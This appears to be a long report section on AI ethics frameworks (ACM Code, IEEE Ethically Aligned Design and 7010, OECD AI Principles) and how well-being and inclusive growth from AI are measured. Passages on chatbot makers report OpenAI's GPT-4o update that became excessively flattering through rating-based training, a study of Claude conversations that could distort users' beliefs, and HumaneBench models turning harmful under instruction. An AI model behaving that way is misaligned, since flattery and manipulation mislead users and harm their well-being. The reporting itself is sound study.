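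The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. In the hard-drive case, for example, 5 of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code would copy the data, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded two students who had barely looked at the material. Murphy-Hill told his university's news service that the team admired ACM's effort but could find no effect on developers' decisions (NC State, 2018).

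The experiment had limited power to detect an effect of the Code. On the collection of users' data, 28 per cent of students who had seen the Code chose the first option, compared with 44 per cent of those who had not, but the sample was too small for even that gap to be significant. The control group had also been told that ethics mattered at the company, so the comparison measured what the Code adds to a general appeal to ethics. The Code may add more when no such appeal has been made. Participants also reported what they would do, without a boss or deadline to worry about.

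Earlier research in other fields was more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite Harrington, who found that codes did little to stop employees in information systems from misusing computers. The 2018 result is therefore evidence against a large effect from reading this code once, but it is only weak evidence about codes in general.

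In a more encouraging side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire would have built the cheating software. The students who did not mention it were more willing to do so (p = 0.013). The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so the students who remembered it may simply have cared more about ethics. Still, people may learn more from what happened to a real company than from a principle.

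### What developers write down

Developers now delegate much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with varying degrees of supervision. They give these agents standing instructions in configuration files, which record what developers ask for in ordinary work rather than in an ethics experiment. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects on GitHub. They compared the files with Australia's eight AI ethics principles rather than the ACM Code, but the first Australian principle, on human, social and environmental well-being, is close to ACM's principle 1.1.

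Two open AI models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, read the files section by section and marked any passage that matched a principle. A file counted if either model marked it. The researchers checked the models against human judgements of 1,055 files, and used separate samples to check which principle the models had chosen. After adjustment for the make-up of the whole collection, about 15 per cent of the files that the models marked were not about ethics, and the models missed about 11 per cent of those that were. Accuracy varied between principles:

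| Principle | Share of all files | Labels that were correct | Relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | 98% | 95% |
| Fairness | 5.6% | 93% | 91% |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | 71% | 65% |
| Well-being | 0.6% | 78% | 80% |

The figure for well-being is about 240 files, compared with more than 8,000 for accountability. Roughly a fifth of the well-being labels were wrong, but the models also missed about a fifth of the relevant passages, so the errors nearly cancel out. The last column may be too generous, because the sample left out passages that both models had missed. Gao and colleagues also assigned each statement to the most specific principle that fitted, which lowers the share for well-being. For example, an instruction to keep software reliable so that users don't lose money counts under reliability. These factors are unlikely to explain a gap of more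 than thirty to one.

Developers mostly used accountability to mean that the agent must stop and get a person's approval before acting. In the well-being files that the researchers read closely, the most common concern was the project's own community. One project, for example, limited agents to ten proposed changes a day per operator so that human reviewers could keep up. Only 18 per cent of these files dealt with the well-being of the software's users. In one of them, the developers of a flight computer for gliders wanted an interface that would not keep pilots staring at the screen. In the sample of 93 files on fairness, the instructions covered matters such as translation and access for disabled people, and none concerned discrimination.

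Gao and colleagues caution that they matched the content of instructions, not the motives behind them, so a rule about approval may be ordinary good engineering. They also did not test whether agents obey. Private companies may write different files, and it is partly to be expected that a file telling an agent how to work on a project focuses on the people who work there. Still, the study suggests that principles affect daily work mainly when someone can turn them into a definite instruction such as "Ask before deleting anything", as opposed to a general aim such as "contribute to human well-being".

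Developers could also discuss benefit in model cards, the documents they publish to describe an AI model's uses and limits. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from guidelines, documentation templates and existing cards, then checked ten cards for them. One requirement was to explain the model's positive impact on individuals and society. Two of the five cards that earlier researchers had praised did so, mentioning uses such as detecting misinformation and building accessibility tools. None of the five cards for models then popular on Hugging Face did. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common this omission is. The requirement appeared in ten of the 26 guidelines but in none of the three templates, so developers who follow one of those templates get no prompt to discuss benefit.

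### Training, identity and refusal

Defenders of codes can answer that a code influences professionals over a career and shouldn't be expected to change a decision within minutes. On this view, teachers use it to train students, it becomes part of how professionals see themselves, and it supports those who refuse an order or report a danger. The drafters wrote in Communications of the ACM that a code which reflects a profession's ethics also clarifies what the profession should strive to be.

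ACM's training booklet teaches a four-step method for analysing a case: consider the people affected, analyse how the Code applies, review the possible actions and evaluate the decision. Wolf's report lists plans for workshops and for linking the Code to university curricula, but includes no measure of whether earlier training changed anyone's conduct. The side result about Volkswagen offers some support for teaching through cases. The evidence on professional identity is weaker, because about half of the experienced developers in the experiment had never heard of ACM.

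The evidence that the Code helps professionals refuse work is mostly anecdotal. In Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, ACM's president recalled that a young programmer had responded to the Code by saying, "Now I know what to tell my boss". A code is useful in this way because it lets an employee cite a professional duty and not only a personal objection. The Google employees who protested in 2018 against the company's Pentagon work showed what staff can achieve together, but their protest does not show that a professional code motivated them.

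Employees who report a danger need protection from retaliation as well as an argument for reporting it. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. ACM treats retaliation against anyone who reports a breach of the Code in good faith as itself a breach, and a member who suffers it can file a complaint. ACM could then discipline the manager responsible, if the manager is also a member, but it could not give a fired engineer her job back.

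## The IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design: human well-being as a measure of success

The ACM's Code requires members to contribute to human well-being but gives them no method for finding out whether they have. *Ethically Aligned Design* tries to supply one, arguing that developers cannot show that AI benefits humanity until they define and measure the benefit. In 2020 a working group published a procedure for doing so.

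The IEEE began the project in 2015. Volunteer committees, each responsible for one chapter, released drafts in 2016 and 2017 and finished the first edition in 2019. Three committees did not finish their chapters in time, including the one on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. IEEE catalogues the document as a white paper, which has less standing than a technical standard. By 2019 the project had led to 14 separate standards projects, and IEEE (2020) counted more than 3,000 volunteers in the wider initiative.

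### Principle 2

Principle 2 of Ethically Aligned Design calls "increased human well-being" "a primary success criterion". The word "a" leaves room for other primary criteria, which could include profit. But the introduction to the principles puts benefits to humanity and nature ahead of "commercial and other considerations", and the recommendation under principle 2 is that well-being should have priority in all system designs. A company can therefore cite the handbook to support treating well-being either as equal to profit or as more important.

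Because the criterion is increased well-being, a developer also has to compare people's well-being with what it was before the system was introduced, or with what it would have been without it. A high score alone doesn't show an increase, since the users of an expensive fitness app, for example, may already have been healthy and content when they bought it.

The main argument of Ethically Aligned Design is that AI products can be legal, profitable and safe to use "yet not positively contribute to human and environmental well-being". For example, a mobile game that breaks no law, injures nobody and earns a good deal of money is a success by the usual measures, even if its players lose an hour's sleep a night. The document itself gives the hypothetical case of a companion robot for old people in assisted living. Its maker rushes it to market without considering well-being, and it leaves its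 owners lonelier.

Ethically Aligned Design argues that money can grow while people suffer. It cites a 2012 International Labour Organization estimate that about 21 million people were in forced labour, which can add to a country's gross domestic product (GDP). This is a strong argument against using GDP as the only measure of success. It is weaker against profit, because an economist might answer that people who pay for a product presumably want it, which makes profit a rough measure of benefit. The case against profit from willing customers has to rest on products that people choose and later regret, or on harm to third parties.

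Human rights come first in the list of principles, and the well-being chapter explains that this order matters because any metric can be used to excuse abuse. A government could cite its nation's culture, which many well-being indices include, to justify ethnic cleansing, or cite stability to justify jailing journalists. Ethically Aligned Design calls this a perversion of well-being metrics and concludes that human rights should be "the floor, and not the ceiling", which makes them a constraint on the pursuit of well-being.

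Ethically Aligned Design does not settle on one account of well-being. Principle 2 rests partly on the OECD's guidelines for measuring subjective well-being and partly on the capability approach. The document endorses no specific measure and encourages developers to choose from surveys, objective statistics such as income and health, composite indices, and even the mood of social media posts. It holds that scientists now agree enough for well-being to be measured reliably. But reliable measurement does not resolve conflicts between the two accounts. Suppose a tutoring app sets its pupils very easy exercises. They enjoy school more and report higher life satisfaction, but they learn less algebra, and two years later they cannot take the courses they want. The app has raised their subjective well-being and reduced their capabilities, and its maker could measure both reliably without knowing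 which should take priority.

### The IEEE 7010 standard

Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) belonged to the working group that wrote IEEE 7010-2020, the procedure that came out of this principle, and they describe it in *IEEE 7010*. It is a "recommended practice", a category between a guide, which describes what users can do, and a full standard, which sets out what they must do. Companies adopt it voluntarily. Its core is a well-being impact assessment with five activities, which the maker of a tutoring app could carry out as follows.

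1. **Identify the people affected.** The company writes down what the app is for, who will use it, who might use it unexpectedly, who else it could affect, and which benefits and harms are likely. It then interviews pupils, teachers, parents and school administrators. This goes further than ordinary product testing, which would probably stop at the pupils.
2. **Choose domains and indicators.** The company builds a dashboard of the indicators that fit its product. For each one it records the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any change it made to the wording. A national survey question may need adapting for one school.
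3. **Plan and collect data.** The company decides whom to survey, how and how often. It takes a baseline before pupils start using the app, and also collects data from similar people who do not use it. It then repeats the measurements over time.
4. **Analyse and improve.** Staff look for changes from the baseline, differences from the comparison group and uses that nobody expected, and they revise the app accordingly.
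5. **Repeat.** The company goes through the cycle again with better indicators, and can report the results to users and the public.

The indicators fall into twelve domains: affect (how people feel), satisfaction with life, psychological or mental well-being, health, education, work, the economy, community, culture, government, human settlements and the environment. AI-ALOE's *AI Ethics*, a page by a US research institute that uses the standard, lists 128 indicators. This breadth makes it harder to overlook an effect, but it also means that most companies will find at least one indicator that has improved.

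Schiff and colleagues give no rule for trading one domain off against another, and the standard leaves the organisation to make most decisions about what to do with the results. The handbook is firmer and expects developers to modify a technology significantly, or even withdraw it, if it proves to reduce well-being "as defined by affected populations".

The handbook also treats human rights as a minimum requirement, whereas the standard includes them as indicators within government, one of its twelve domains. A company that works only from its dashboard could come to see a rights violation as one poor figure among many good ones. The working group regarded the standard as consistent with human rights, but a company would need a separate check to keep them as a constraint.

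Another difficulty is that useful data might include clicks, health readings or facial expressions, all of which are sensitive. Ethically Aligned Design would allow well-being metrics only with people's consent and strict rules on how companies collect and use the data. The company behind the tutoring app would have to ask children and their parents for information about the children's happiness so that it could improve its product. Some will reasonably refuse, and the pupils who remain in the survey may not be typical.

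### What an average can hide

Suppose 1,000 pupils rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 before they start using the app and again six months later. Four fifths of them gain 0.3 points and the rest lose 0.6.

| Pupils | Number | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly satisfied at the start | 800 | 7.5 | 7.8 | +0.3 |
| Less satisfied at the start | 200 | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 7.00 | 7.12 | +0.12 |

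The company can truthfully report that average life satisfaction rose by 0.12 points. But the pupils who were worst off are now even worse off, and the gap between the two groups has grown from 2.5 points to 3.4. If the company followed the ACM's rule of giving priority to the less advantaged and counted the smaller group's losses double, the average gain would be zero, and any higher weight would make it negative.

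The table does not show that the app caused the changes. The company may have taken its baseline during exams and run the second survey just before the summer holidays, so it also needs scores from similar pupils without the app. Suppose 1,000 such pupils became 0.2 points more satisfied over the same months, whatever their starting level. Subtracting 0.2 from each group's change gives the app's estimated effect, which is +0.1 for the larger group and −0.8 for the smaller one. The overall effect is −0.08, a small average loss instead of the small benefit that first appeared.

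Even that figure is uncertain. If individual pupils' changes vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible for a single survey question, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall effect runs from about −0.25 to +0.1. The company could not tell whether the app was slightly good or slightly bad on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true average effect of 0.12, it would need roughly 4,400 pupils with the app and as many without it. The harm to the less satisfied pupils is much easier to detect. With 200 of them in each group, the interval runs from about −1.2 to −0.4. A company that decides in advance to look separately at its worst-off users can therefore detect harm to them even if the study is too small to show whether the average effect is good or bad.

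Critics of well-being assessment often point to this problem of attribution. Many things affect how satisfied people are with their lives, and one product usually has only a small effect. Schiff and colleagues accept that linking changes in well-being to a particular system is difficult in theory and practice, but argue that organisations should still make good-faith efforts and refine their methods. On its own this is a rather weak reply, since a company could make such efforts for years and learn nothing.

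Havrda and Rakova (2020) propose measuring a product's effect on well-being with the methods that economists use to evaluate public policy. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the product, so any other differences between the two groups should be due to luck. When a trial is impossible, evaluators can compare changes over time, match each user with a similar non-user, or compare people just above and below a cut-off. For example, if a school gives an app only to pupils who score below 50 on a test, pupils who scored 49 and 51 are nearly alike, except that only those who scored 49 have the app.

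These methods answer the objection when some people have the product and others do not. They work less well for effects on a whole community. If every school in a country uses the app and teachers change how they teach, there may be no suitable comparison group. This problem is especially likely in the domains of culture and government.

### Uses of the standard

When the standard came out, nobody had published a case study of its use. Education researchers were among the first to try it. *Investigating the Well-being Impacts of Educational Technologies Supported by Learning Analytics* (Hakami and Hernández-Leo, 2021) applied its initial phase to a set of educational technologies. That phase identifies possible effects on well-being, which are measured later.

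AI-ALOE, the National Institute for Adult Learning and Online Education, went further by assigning a team to apply the standard to all of its AI teaching tools. The team could, in principle, recommend stopping a tool's development. In its late 2024 newsletter, AI-ALOE (2024) charted the team's progress with each tool. The numerical results in the same issue concern learning and retention. For instance, 81 per cent of students stayed on in classes with Jill Watson, an AI teaching assistant, compared with 73 per cent in classes without it.

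Other results in the newsletter show why attribution is hard even for outcomes much simpler than well-being. Students who used Jill Watson more than three times averaged 91.4 per cent, against 86.6 for the others. Keen students may both ask more questions and get better marks, so the assistant may explain only part of the difference, or none. In one of two separate experiments, an AI coach for ecological modelling helped graduate students in cognitive science build more complex models. In the other, an undergraduate ecology course with time limits, the students without the coach built the more complex models. Testing the coach only on the graduates would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the undergraduates.

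These applications come from universities, which have less reason than companies to hide bad results. IEEE (2020) lists the standard as active, with no current projects for the working group that wrote it. Under the IEEE's rules, a standard loses its active status after ten years without revision, which would happen to this one in 2030. A newer group, the IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, aims to extend 7010 with further metrics, practical guides and pilot projects. Its organisers want technologies that demonstrably contribute to well-being as well as doing less harm.

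### Facebook's change of target

The largest attempt to steer a product towards well-being began before the standard existed. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts in its news feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for well-being, whereas passively watching videos may not be. He expected people to spend less time on the site. Later that month he told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had already reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

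Facebook could not observe well-being every time someone opened the feed, so its engineers scored interactions instead. A like earned one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment thirty, according to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in September 2021. People often write long comments because they are angry, so divisive posts did well. Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. One Polish political party told the company that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. Facebook later removed part of the boost for posts about politics and health.

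This is a clear example of gaming, because publishers and parties learned what the ranking rewarded and produced more of it, although nobody at Facebook had set out to promote anger. Havrda and Rakova think metrics are inherently prone to gaming. They propose treating indicators as one tool among several, revising the list regularly with the people affected, and letting governments and civil rights groups take part in the testing. This would have helped at Facebook, where staff noticed the problem well before outsiders could. It doesn't remove the incentive, since any number used to decide which posts people see is worth manipulating. A survey that only informs the company's decisions a few times a year is a safer indicator, because publishers gain much less by distorting it.

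The episode is also weak evidence against well-being as a goal, because the engineers optimised for comments and reshares, and a comment can be friendly or part of a quarrel. Researchers had to ask users to find out how the platform affected their well-being.

### Trials on platforms and chatbots

In a 2025 study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited about 35,000 users before the 2020 US election and paid a randomly chosen group to stay off one of the platforms for six weeks. The comparison group stayed off for only the first week. On an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, people who left Facebook for all six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better than the comparison group, and those who left Instagram scored 0.04 better.

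These effects are small. On a life-satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.06 standard deviations would be 0.12 points, the same as the tutoring app's apparent gain, and the researchers needed thousands of people to detect it. The effects again differed between groups. In an exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for most of the Facebook effect and women under 25 for most of the Instagram effect. The benefit of leaving social media may also have been larger than usual because the study took place in the weeks before a bitter election.

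Trials of chatbots have so far been smaller, and their results depend on what the chatbot is for. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a mental health treatment chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. About half got the chatbot for four weeks and the rest joined a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list, so the trial supports an effect of about 3.5 points rather than the full 6.1. That is still a large effect, but people on a waiting list know they are not getting treatment, which may account for some of the difference. Staff also supervised Therabot's messages more closely than any company could supervise a popular chatbot.

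In another 2025 trial, Fang and colleagues at MIT worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

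### What chatbot makers measure

OpenAI saw the weakness of easy indicators in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a few days because the chatbot had become excessively flattering. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results from tests with a small share of users. The ratings had rewarded the model for agreeing with people, even though users were not trying to manipulate it.

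Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but even that rate affects many people when a chatbot has millions of users. Users tended to rate conversations with the potential for distortion more favourably than others. If that holds generally, a company that trains its models on immediate satisfaction will sometimes push them away from supporting users' well-being.

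In August 2025 OpenAI said that it judged ChatGPT less by time spent or clicks than by whether people did what they came to do, and that it also paid attention to whether they came back. A returning user may have found the chatbot useful or become dependent on it, so this indicator has much the same problem as Facebook's comments.

Two months later the company published estimates of distress among its users. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people. Clinicians who compared a newer model's answers with GPT-4o's found that the newer model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers, though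 the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

These are useful measures of risk, and the drop in bad answers is probably a real improvement, but the measures would cover only part of an IEEE 7010 assessment. OpenAI counted signs of distress in conversations and graded the chatbot's replies, but it did not report whether those users felt better a month later. Many people in despair look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is available at any hour, so the percentages alone don't show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused, how much it relieved and how much users merely described to it.

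### Benchmarks of flourishing, and whose idea of it

Other groups have tried to test the models directly. In 2025 Gloo, a US technology company that serves churches, released a benchmark of 1,229 questions on seven aspects of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The best of the 28 models it tested scored 72 out of 100, below Gloo's target of 90. Models tended to do worst on faith, character and meaning.

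Gloo combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, if there were only two aspects, a model that scored 90 on one and 40 on the other would have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60, the square root of 90 times 40. This partly solves the problem of averages hiding a bad result in one aspect of life, but it doesn't address differences between people.

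HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology published later that year, tests how consistently a model protects users' interests. It gave popular models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals, under ordinary instructions, instructions to put well-being first, and instructions to disregard it. The models did better when told to put well-being first, but most became harmful when told to disregard it. A chatbot's effect on its users may therefore depend heavily on the company that deploys it, and a single score under ordinary instructions would not show this.

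Both benchmarks are cheap to run before a product's release, when no baseline or follow-up survey is possible. But they assess what a model writes, not how it affects users' lives. A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, without benefiting anyone. Trials like those of Therabot and ChatGPT are slower and more expensive, but they are the only way to find out whether a good score is associated with better lives.

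Gloo's faith score also illustrates the objection that measuring well-being is paternalistic. An atheist may not want a chatbot to be marked down for leaving religion out of its advice, and a believer may feel that a benchmark without faith omits the most important part of life. More generally, if adults enjoy talking to a chatbot for four hours a day, it is not obvious that an engineer should decide they would be better off doing something else.

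*Ethically Aligned Design* addresses part of this difficulty by recommending that developers choose metrics with the people affected, including those who never use the product, and keep revising the choice. This works well when the affected people roughly agree, as the parents at one school might. It is harder to apply to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users in many countries, who would choose different indicators and weight them differently.

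Developers who refuse to measure well-being still influence people, because a product trained on clicks or approval steers users towards whatever they click on or approve of. A company can be less paternalistic by informing users and leaving the decision to them. OpenAI took this approach in August 2025, when ChatGPT began to suggest a break during long sessions. Users can dismiss the message, which respects their choice, but the people most dependent on the chatbot are probably also the most likely to dismiss it.

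## The OECD AI Principles: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 member states compare statistics and coordinate economic policy, wrote a criterion for judging AI by its effects on whole populations. A finance ministry has to consider millions of people who use different products or none at all, whereas the maker of a tutoring app can survey its pupils. The OECD included the criterion in its 2019 Recommendation on AI, which it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on the subject.

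Forty-two countries originally signed the OECD principles (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019). A month later, G20 leaders in Osaka welcomed a version of them, which brought the ideas to China, India and Russia, members of the G20 but not the OECD. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* reports that Saudi Arabia is now one of ten non-members that have joined the Recommendation itself.

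The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI, numbered 1.1 to 1.5, and five recommendations to governments, numbered 2.1 to 2.5. The goal is in principle 1.1.

### The revision of 2024

The 2019 version of principle 1.1 ended with "thus invigorating inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". In May 2024 ministers changed the ending to "thus invigorating inclusive growth, well-being, sustainable development and environmental sustainability". The heading and the rest of the sentence, including "protecting natural environments", stayed the same.

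The OECD (2024) report that proposed the change called it a minor addition and explained that environmental sustainability had become much more important in five years. Training and running AI systems uses energy and water, emits greenhouse gases and creates electronic waste. According to the report, readers should understand the principle as endorsing energy-efficient AI. The sentence alone barely suggests this, because it presents protecting nature as something to achieve with AI and does not mention what AI consumes.

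### Who should pursue what

Under principle 1.1, stakeholders should engage in responsible stewardship of AI "in pursuit of beneficial outcomes for people and the planet". The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines stakeholders as everyone involved in AI or affected by it, even indirectly. A lorry driver who loses work to self-driving trucks is therefore a stakeholder, with the same duty of stewardship as the trucks' manufacturer. The principle is inclusive, but it gives everyone the same goal without assigning anyone a particular task.

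The phrase "in pursuit of" requires effort in the right direction but not a result. The outcomes listed after "such as" are only examples: augmenting human capabilities and creativity, promoting the inclusion of underrepresented groups, reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments. A company that makes music software could therefore point to creativity and ignore inequality.

The principle puts growth and well-being last, after "thus", as results of the beneficial outcomes. Politicians more often promise growth first and social benefits later. The OECD is also making a factual claim, that these outcomes lead to growth and well-being, and it may be wrong in some cases. Reducing income inequality makes growth more inclusive almost by definition, but protecting a forest from a mine may reduce growth, at least for some years.

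Principle 1.2, on the rule of law and human rights, applies to "AI actors", a smaller group who play an active part in building, deploying or operating AI systems. They should also set up safeguards such as human oversight. This principle works more like a constraint. A lender can test whether its system discriminates before using it, and if it does, a regulator knows whom to ask. The division between the two principles is imperfect, since principle 1.2 also lists social justice, which depends on results across a whole society.

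The two principles can conflict. Suppose a bank uses phone records to lend to people with no credit history. More poor people can borrow, which advances inclusion under principle 1.1, but the bank also learns whom they call and where they go, which threatens their privacy under principle 1.2. Because the principles are complementary, the bank should first look for a design that satisfies both, perhaps by accepting rent receipts instead. If no such design exists, neither principle has priority in the text.

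The OECD addresses distribution most plainly in recommendation 2.4. It recommends that governments support workers who lose their jobs, for instance through training and social protection, and "aim to ensure that the benefits from AI are broadly and fairly shared". It does not quantify "broadly" or "fairly".

### From the principle to national policy

Governments put the Recommendation into practice mainly through national AI strategies. Few countries had one in 2017, but by January 2024 the states that had joined the Recommendation had 41 in total. The OECD tracks these strategies through its AI Policy Observatory, an online database. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact person in each of about 70 jurisdictions to report new policies, with details such as budgets and target groups.

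In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, more than 300 of them related to principle 1.1. France helps small and medium-sized firms to adopt AI, a British programme studies why so few women work in data science, and Portugal uses AI against illegal fishing. The OECD concluded from such initiatives that there was evidence of progress on the principle. The initiatives are evidence of activity, but governments report their own, and a list of programmes does not show whether small firms caught up with large ones or whether more women found jobs. In the same report, the OECD notes that countries rarely monitor and evaluate their strategies, though it expects this to change.

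The OECD has separate guidance for companies, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). In the foreword, it promises a balanced approach that enhances AI's opportunities while addressing its risks. But due diligence is mostly a way of finding and preventing harm, so a company could follow the guidance conscientiously, hurt nobody, and still sell a product that benefits only people who are already rich. Developers of advanced AI can also file public reports under a framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. The stated purpose of the framework's new version is to make measures against risk transparent and comparable. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series of articles on reports filed under that version.

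The OECD's committee must report to member states on the Recommendation by May 2029, and at least every ten years after that. This is a long interval, given that AI needed a new definition after four years.

### What the indicators measure

Recommendation 2.5 calls on governments to develop internationally comparable indicators of AI "research, development and deployment" and to gather evidence of progress on the principles. The indicators are much easier to produce than the evidence, since countries can count research papers and data centres without agreeing on what a fair share is.

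On 19 February 2026 the OECD released the OECD.AI Index, which compares how far countries have carried out the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). The index combines 28 AI-specific indicators, with component scores between 0 and 1 (OECD, 2026). Its components follow the five recommendations to governments, which cover research, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Principle 1.1 has no component of its own. Skills and access to technology help bring about inclusion, but AI-specific indicators leave out general statistics that would measure it more directly, such as the income of the poorest fifth.

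Other indexes have a similar gap. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts them into those that measure AI development, adoption and readiness, and those that assess governance, ethics and democratic values. A country could score well on both kinds while most of its people gained nothing. Another OECD (2026) measure maps AI's capabilities to occupations, which shows whose work AI could change but not who will be better or worse off.

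A small example shows why this matters. Suppose nine people earn 10 each and a tenth earns 110, so their total income is 200. AI then lifts the top income to 130. Total income has grown by 10 per cent, an excellent result for any economy, but the median income, that of the person in the middle, is still 10. The same extra 20 could have reached people in other ways:

| Who gets the extra 20 | Growth in total income | Growth in median income | Top earner's share afterwards |
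|---|---|---|---|
| The top earner | 10% | 0% | 59% |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| Everyone, 2 each | 10% | 20% | 51% |

Everyone gains in the second and third rows, but only the third clearly reduces inequality, one of the examples in principle 1.1. In the second, the top earner's share stays at 55 per cent and the gap in money widens from 100 to 110. Total and average income are identical in all three rows, so a government that tracks only those figures cannot distinguish between them.

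### Gains between countries

Economists at the OECD and Harvard have made some of the most detailed projections of who will gain from AI. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimated AI's effect on real income per head in the OECD and G20 economies over the next ten years. For each industry in each country, they multiplied three quantities: the productivity gain on a task when a worker uses AI, the share of tasks that AI can help with, and the expected rise in the share of firms using it. They set the productivity gain per task at 30 per cent, based on experiments. If AI can help with half the tasks in an industry and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the industry's productivity would grow by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent, over the decade.

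They then put these figures into a model of world trade, so that cheaper goods and stronger competitors abroad also affect each country's income. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per head. After ten years, this makes income per head roughly 1 per cent higher at the bottom of the range and 10 per cent higher at the top. Their summary, *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI* (2026), puts Mexico and Colombia near the bottom, and Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States near the top. The countries near the top have large finance and technology industries, and their firms are better placed to adopt AI.

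Poorer countries might benefit from AI by buying cheaper imports from countries that use it. Filippucci and colleagues tested this by modelling each country in turn as the only one not to adopt AI. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 points a year, because its own producers lost sales to foreign competitors. Learning from trading partners could help more. Under a deliberately strong assumption about such learning, Mexico's gains roughly tripled, but the ranking of countries changed only modestly.

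These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The average gain is about 50 per cent larger if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, and about 40 per cent smaller if it spreads as slowly as electricity. The estimates of which tasks AI can help with are based on what language models could do in 2023, so they may well be too low for the systems of 2026. The finding that rich countries gain more is more secure, because other researchers expect the same. An earlier OECD paper, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), warned that low-income countries could benefit less because they have few knowledge-intensive services, weaker digital infrastructure and lower levels of education. The Asset reports another projection, in which AI raises average GDP in advanced economies by over 2 percentage points more than in emerging ones within a decade. Policy could narrow this difference considerably,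 since it would fall below 1 point if countries halved their gaps with the United States in preparedness for AI.

The OECD and Harvard study has a more basic limit as a measure of inclusive growth. It measures welfare as average real income and assumes that the employed share of the population stays constant. It can therefore show that Mexico gains less than Switzerland, but it would give Mexico the same score whether one person in ten received all the income or everyone received an equal share.

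### Gains between workers

Fan and Nguyen (2026) came closer to an indicator of inclusion within countries in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They used five samples of a million conversations each with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, taken between January 2025 and February 2026. They matched the conversations to occupations, multiplied the hours saved by local wages, and scaled the result up to all AI platforms. They estimated that the time saved was worth about $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of the combined GDP of 86 countries. High-income countries accounted for 96 per cent of that value. It equalled 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income ones.

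Fan and Nguyen calculated an AI concentration index to see who saves the time within a country. They ranked occupations by pay and compared each one's share of workers with its share of the hours saved. The index is zero if the two shares match, and approaches 1 as the savings concentrate in the best-paid occupations. It was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. In the United States, the lowest-paid 48 per cent of workers were in occupations with only 11 per cent of the hours saved. But the index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months, as people began to use AI for more office work, sales and teaching.

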